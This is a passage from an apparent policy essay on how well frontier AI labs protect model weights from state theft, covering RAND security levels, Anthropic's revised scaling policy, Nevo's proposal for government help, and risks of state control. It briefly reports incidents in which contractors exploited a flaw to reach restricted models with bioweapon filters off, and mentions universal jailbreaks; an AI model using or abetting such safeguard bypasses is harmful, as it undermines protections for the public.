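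Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that the two labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thought the labs' cybersecurity budgets did not match their warnings about risk. Mehta quotes her as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is reasonable, because an outsider can't see most of the controls on RAND's list and could easily miss a defence or a weakness. But Anthropic's own account is not much more favourable. According to Faisal, its August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, "out of scope" for its safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop these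 attackers and that it was investing heavily to become able to. Since RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access, a lab whose safeguards exclude even just the more skilled insiders could well end up just below SL3.

Anthropic had narrowed its standard in May 2025, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains why. Anthropic worried mainly that many people might get hold of an unguarded model and use it to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. This reasoning makes sense if the danger comes from large numbers of amateurs, but much less sense if a state wants the model for its own research, because the state needs only one copy and one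 employee to take it.

Recent incidents also suggest that the labs still have work to do at the lower security levels. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few Anthropic contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, though nobody took any weights. Breaking into a lab is much less serious than stealing a model, but these intruders had far fewer resources than a state, and a company doesn't need a government's help to keep out people like them.

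Public promises were weaker still when Nevo reviewed them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. If the Financial Times is right about OpenAI, the company's security is better than it had promised.

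### Anthropic's case against going first

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding security measures are now among the recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) defended the change in a post published with the new version. It said it had managed its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but the stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. For example, it quoted RAND's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities were more ambiguous than expected and that the political climate was against regulation.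 It could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

The difficulty of SL5 can't explain why Anthropic won't commit to SL4. A company that can't reach SL5 alone may still be able to reach SL4, or at least to spend more on security. RAND did not say that SL4 was impossible, or that it depended on government help. SL4 is also roughly what Anthropic recommends even for the whole industry, both for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons and for models that automate AI research.

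SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's stated aim. For models that automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states would not become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. But a model that can do the work of a leading research team is an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which SL4 is not meant to stop.

Anthropic's better argument is that if one developer stops to improve its security while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. This argument has some merit, and it applies to SL4 as much as to SL5. Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models and a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing each one. The chance that it gets at least one is 75 percent. If one lab reduces its own risk to 10 percent, that chance falls only to 55 percent, but if both labs do, it falls to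 19 percent. In practice the state would probably concentrate on the weaker lab, so acting alone would achieve even less.

But 55 percent is better than 75, and the lab that acts also protects its own investment. The argument gives Anthropic a reason to want rules for everyone, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's current spending is right.

The policy makes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information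 to tell which situation it is in. The most likely situation seems to be a close race in which nobody has strong security, and in that case these promises don't require Anthropic to do anything.

Anthropic's plan for security against the strongest states centres on "moonshot" research projects, which look for unusual ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It aims to fund and complete these projects, and had launched them by April 2026, according to its policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). A company can start this work without a government. But Anthropic lists the projects among public goals that it says are not hard commitments and may change. The projects could also be completed and still fail, so they are a poor substitute for a promise to reach a given security level by a given date.

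The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was fairly sympathetic. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. The preference for honesty seems right for SL5, but Anthropic could have been just as honest about SL5 while setting itself a deadline for SL4.

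### What a company can't buy

Some of what SL5 requires is hard for even a company with unlimited money to get without government help. The clearest example is staff vetting. RAND's experts rated recruiting or coercing staff among the easiest routes for OC5 attackers, and a lab that improves only its computer security leaves those routes open.

Labs have begun to take state espionage seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic says it vets its personnel strictly. In a filing before its stock market listing, it said that people had applied for jobs under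 false identities, that it expected more to do so, and that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

Former spies know what to look for, but they lose their legal powers when they leave government. A private employer can check references and criminal records but can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts abroad, and employment law limits what it may ask and whom it may turn away. This is probably why Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. Nobody outside government can easily find out, since a company doesn't learn about the agents it failed to catch.

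A security clearance doesn't guarantee that an employee will protect secrets. Edward Snowden had one when he copied large numbers of NSA files. An honest employee may also become a risk years later if a foreign government threatens a relative. Vetting therefore has to continue after hiring, and a company will do it better if someone tells it which methods foreign intelligence services are currently using. Mehta reports that Rosen thinks labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise.

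Labs would also struggle to test their defences alone. To claim SL5, a lab needs reason to believe it could stop an OC5 operation, and intelligence agencies are the organisations that know how to mount one. A commercial testing firm can find many of the same flaws, but it is unlikely to have a stock of zero-days or to be allowed to bribe staff. Anthropic's dispute with RAND's reviewers is a smaller case of the same problem, because settling what level a lab has reached takes someone with both access to its systems and the skill of a serious attacker.

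Governments now have another reason to care. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that US authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. But a mathematical discovery of this kind may fit on a few sheets of paper, so the lab would have to depend on its staff and the physical security of its rooms to protect it. The discoveries might also weaken SL5 directly, because its links between sites rely on encryption.

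### Nevo's five-part sprint

Nevo has proposed a national programme to supply the missing pieces. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years, but Nevo thinks each part would be useful on its own.

| Part | What government would do | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Share methods for auditing code; develop tools that rewrite insecure software or prove that it behaves as specified | The NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA |
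| Hardware | Release or license anti-tamper technology; fund secure chips; trace where components come from | Mainly the Commerce Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation |
| Personnel | Design screening for staff with sensitive access; advise on access controls; set up channels for reporting threats | CISA, with the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
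| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then build full-scale SL5 data centres | The Defense or Energy Department, with CAISI on the feasibility study |
| Integrated operations | Run mock attacks every quarter; report on threats; speed up clearances for key staff | The NSA, US Cyber Command, the CIA and other intelligence agencies |

The mock attacks would use zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, and some would use an employee's credentials. The lab would have to fix critical findings quickly. These tests would show better than anything else in the proposal whether a supposed SL5 site met that standard.

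Nevo's hardware proposals also call for anti-tamper technology, which a company can't develop faster just by spending more. The US government already has such technology but has declined to share it for fear of giving its secrets away. Nevo wants agencies to release or license what they can and to set up places where specialists try to break into AI hardware. For suppliers, Nevo proposes lists of trusted vendors and a reserve of critical components, modeled on the national oil reserve.

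Most of this is research, advice and testing, and leaves companies in charge of their models. But Nevo would have the government own the full-scale data centres and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories, where contractors manage government-owned sites. Nevo argues that nobody is likely to build such a centre without government support. Large technology companies already spend tens of billions on data centres, so money is probably a smaller obstacle than the fact that much of the benefit would go to others.

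The larger pieces still seem to be missing. In August 2026 RAND's own SL5 inference centre still had no prototype, which suggests that nobody had built the pilot Nevo wanted. That December, Rosen was still asking for classified threat assessments for labs. In its February post, Anthropic complained that federal discussion of AI safety had not yet gained much traction and that policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Companies have an interest in saying this, since it makes their own slow progress look more excusable.

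### Reasons to keep the state out

The most serious objection to government help is that it may turn into government control. Whoever owns the building that holds the best model and decides who may enter has great influence over how people use the model. If that model can do most AI research, a government could gain an advantage over its rivals and over its own courts, legislature and voters. Classification would make abuse harder to notice because fewer outsiders could look for it.

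Labs raise a similar problem. Anthropic recommends that, once AI automates research, developers restrict what any insider can do with the models, "up to and including the company’s CEO". The same should apply to generals and presidents. A government-owned site would need rules that stop officials from using the model alone or changing it in secret, and a body outside the executive branch to check that they comply. Nevo's proposal ends with state ownership but does not discuss these safeguards, which is a significant gap.

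Foreign staff would also have reason to worry, because US security clearances are normally open only to citizens. Frontier labs recruit from around the world, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If every researcher needed a clearance, a lab could lose people it can't replace, and some might go to competitors abroad. The US government has already restricted access by nationality, in the 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models.

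Nevo's proposal partly answers this. It calls for screening designed for AI staff and cites US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. Private companies operate most American nuclear plants and screen their workers under federal rules without giving each one a clearance. A lab could apply the strictest checks to the few people who can reach the weights and lighter ones to everyone else. But research ideas and cryptographic discoveries are spread much more widely than access to the weights, so a lab that wants to protect them too has to vet more people.

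Clearances are also slow. If investigations took nine months, a lab that began them when it decided to activate SL5 would miss the Task Force's six-month target by three months. To meet the target, it would have to vet people in advance, including many who might never need clearance, and new recruits would have to wait before they could do their jobs. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key industry staff, which would help with threat briefings but probably not with vetting a whole research department.

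The agencies have had security failures of their own. On the same day as the report about the labs, the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used AI tools to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). An agency that tests a lab has a list of the lab's weaknesses afterward. If it stores that list on a network China has already breached, the test might make the lab less safe.

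This is a good argument against giving an agency the weights or detailed plans of the defences, but a poor one against accepting any help. A lab can receive threat reports without sending much back, and it can insist that the results of mock attacks stay on its own isolated network. A more awkward problem is that the NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer to keep a valuable zero-day for its own operations even if a lab runs the vulnerable software.

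### Help without ownership

Government could do a good deal without owning anything. It could brief a few cleared employees at each lab, test the labs' systems by attacking them with permission, and release some of its hardware technology. It could also require better security by law, as Neuberger wants. This would address Anthropic's worry about competition among American labs, since all of them would bear the cost, but it wouldn't bind Chinese labs.

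A legal requirement for SL4 would be easier to justify at present than one for SL5, because SL5 needs equipment that nobody sells. The law would also need to provide for independent inspectors with access to the labs' systems. Otherwise the companies would go on disputing outsiders' ratings, and the public would have little basis for deciding who was right.

Governments might also reduce how much security labs need. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the US and China both joined such a regime, the strongest remaining thieves might be well below OC5 in capability. Only governments could negotiate that, and each would need a way to check that the other's spies had stopped. This is difficult because the most successful thefts go unnoticed.
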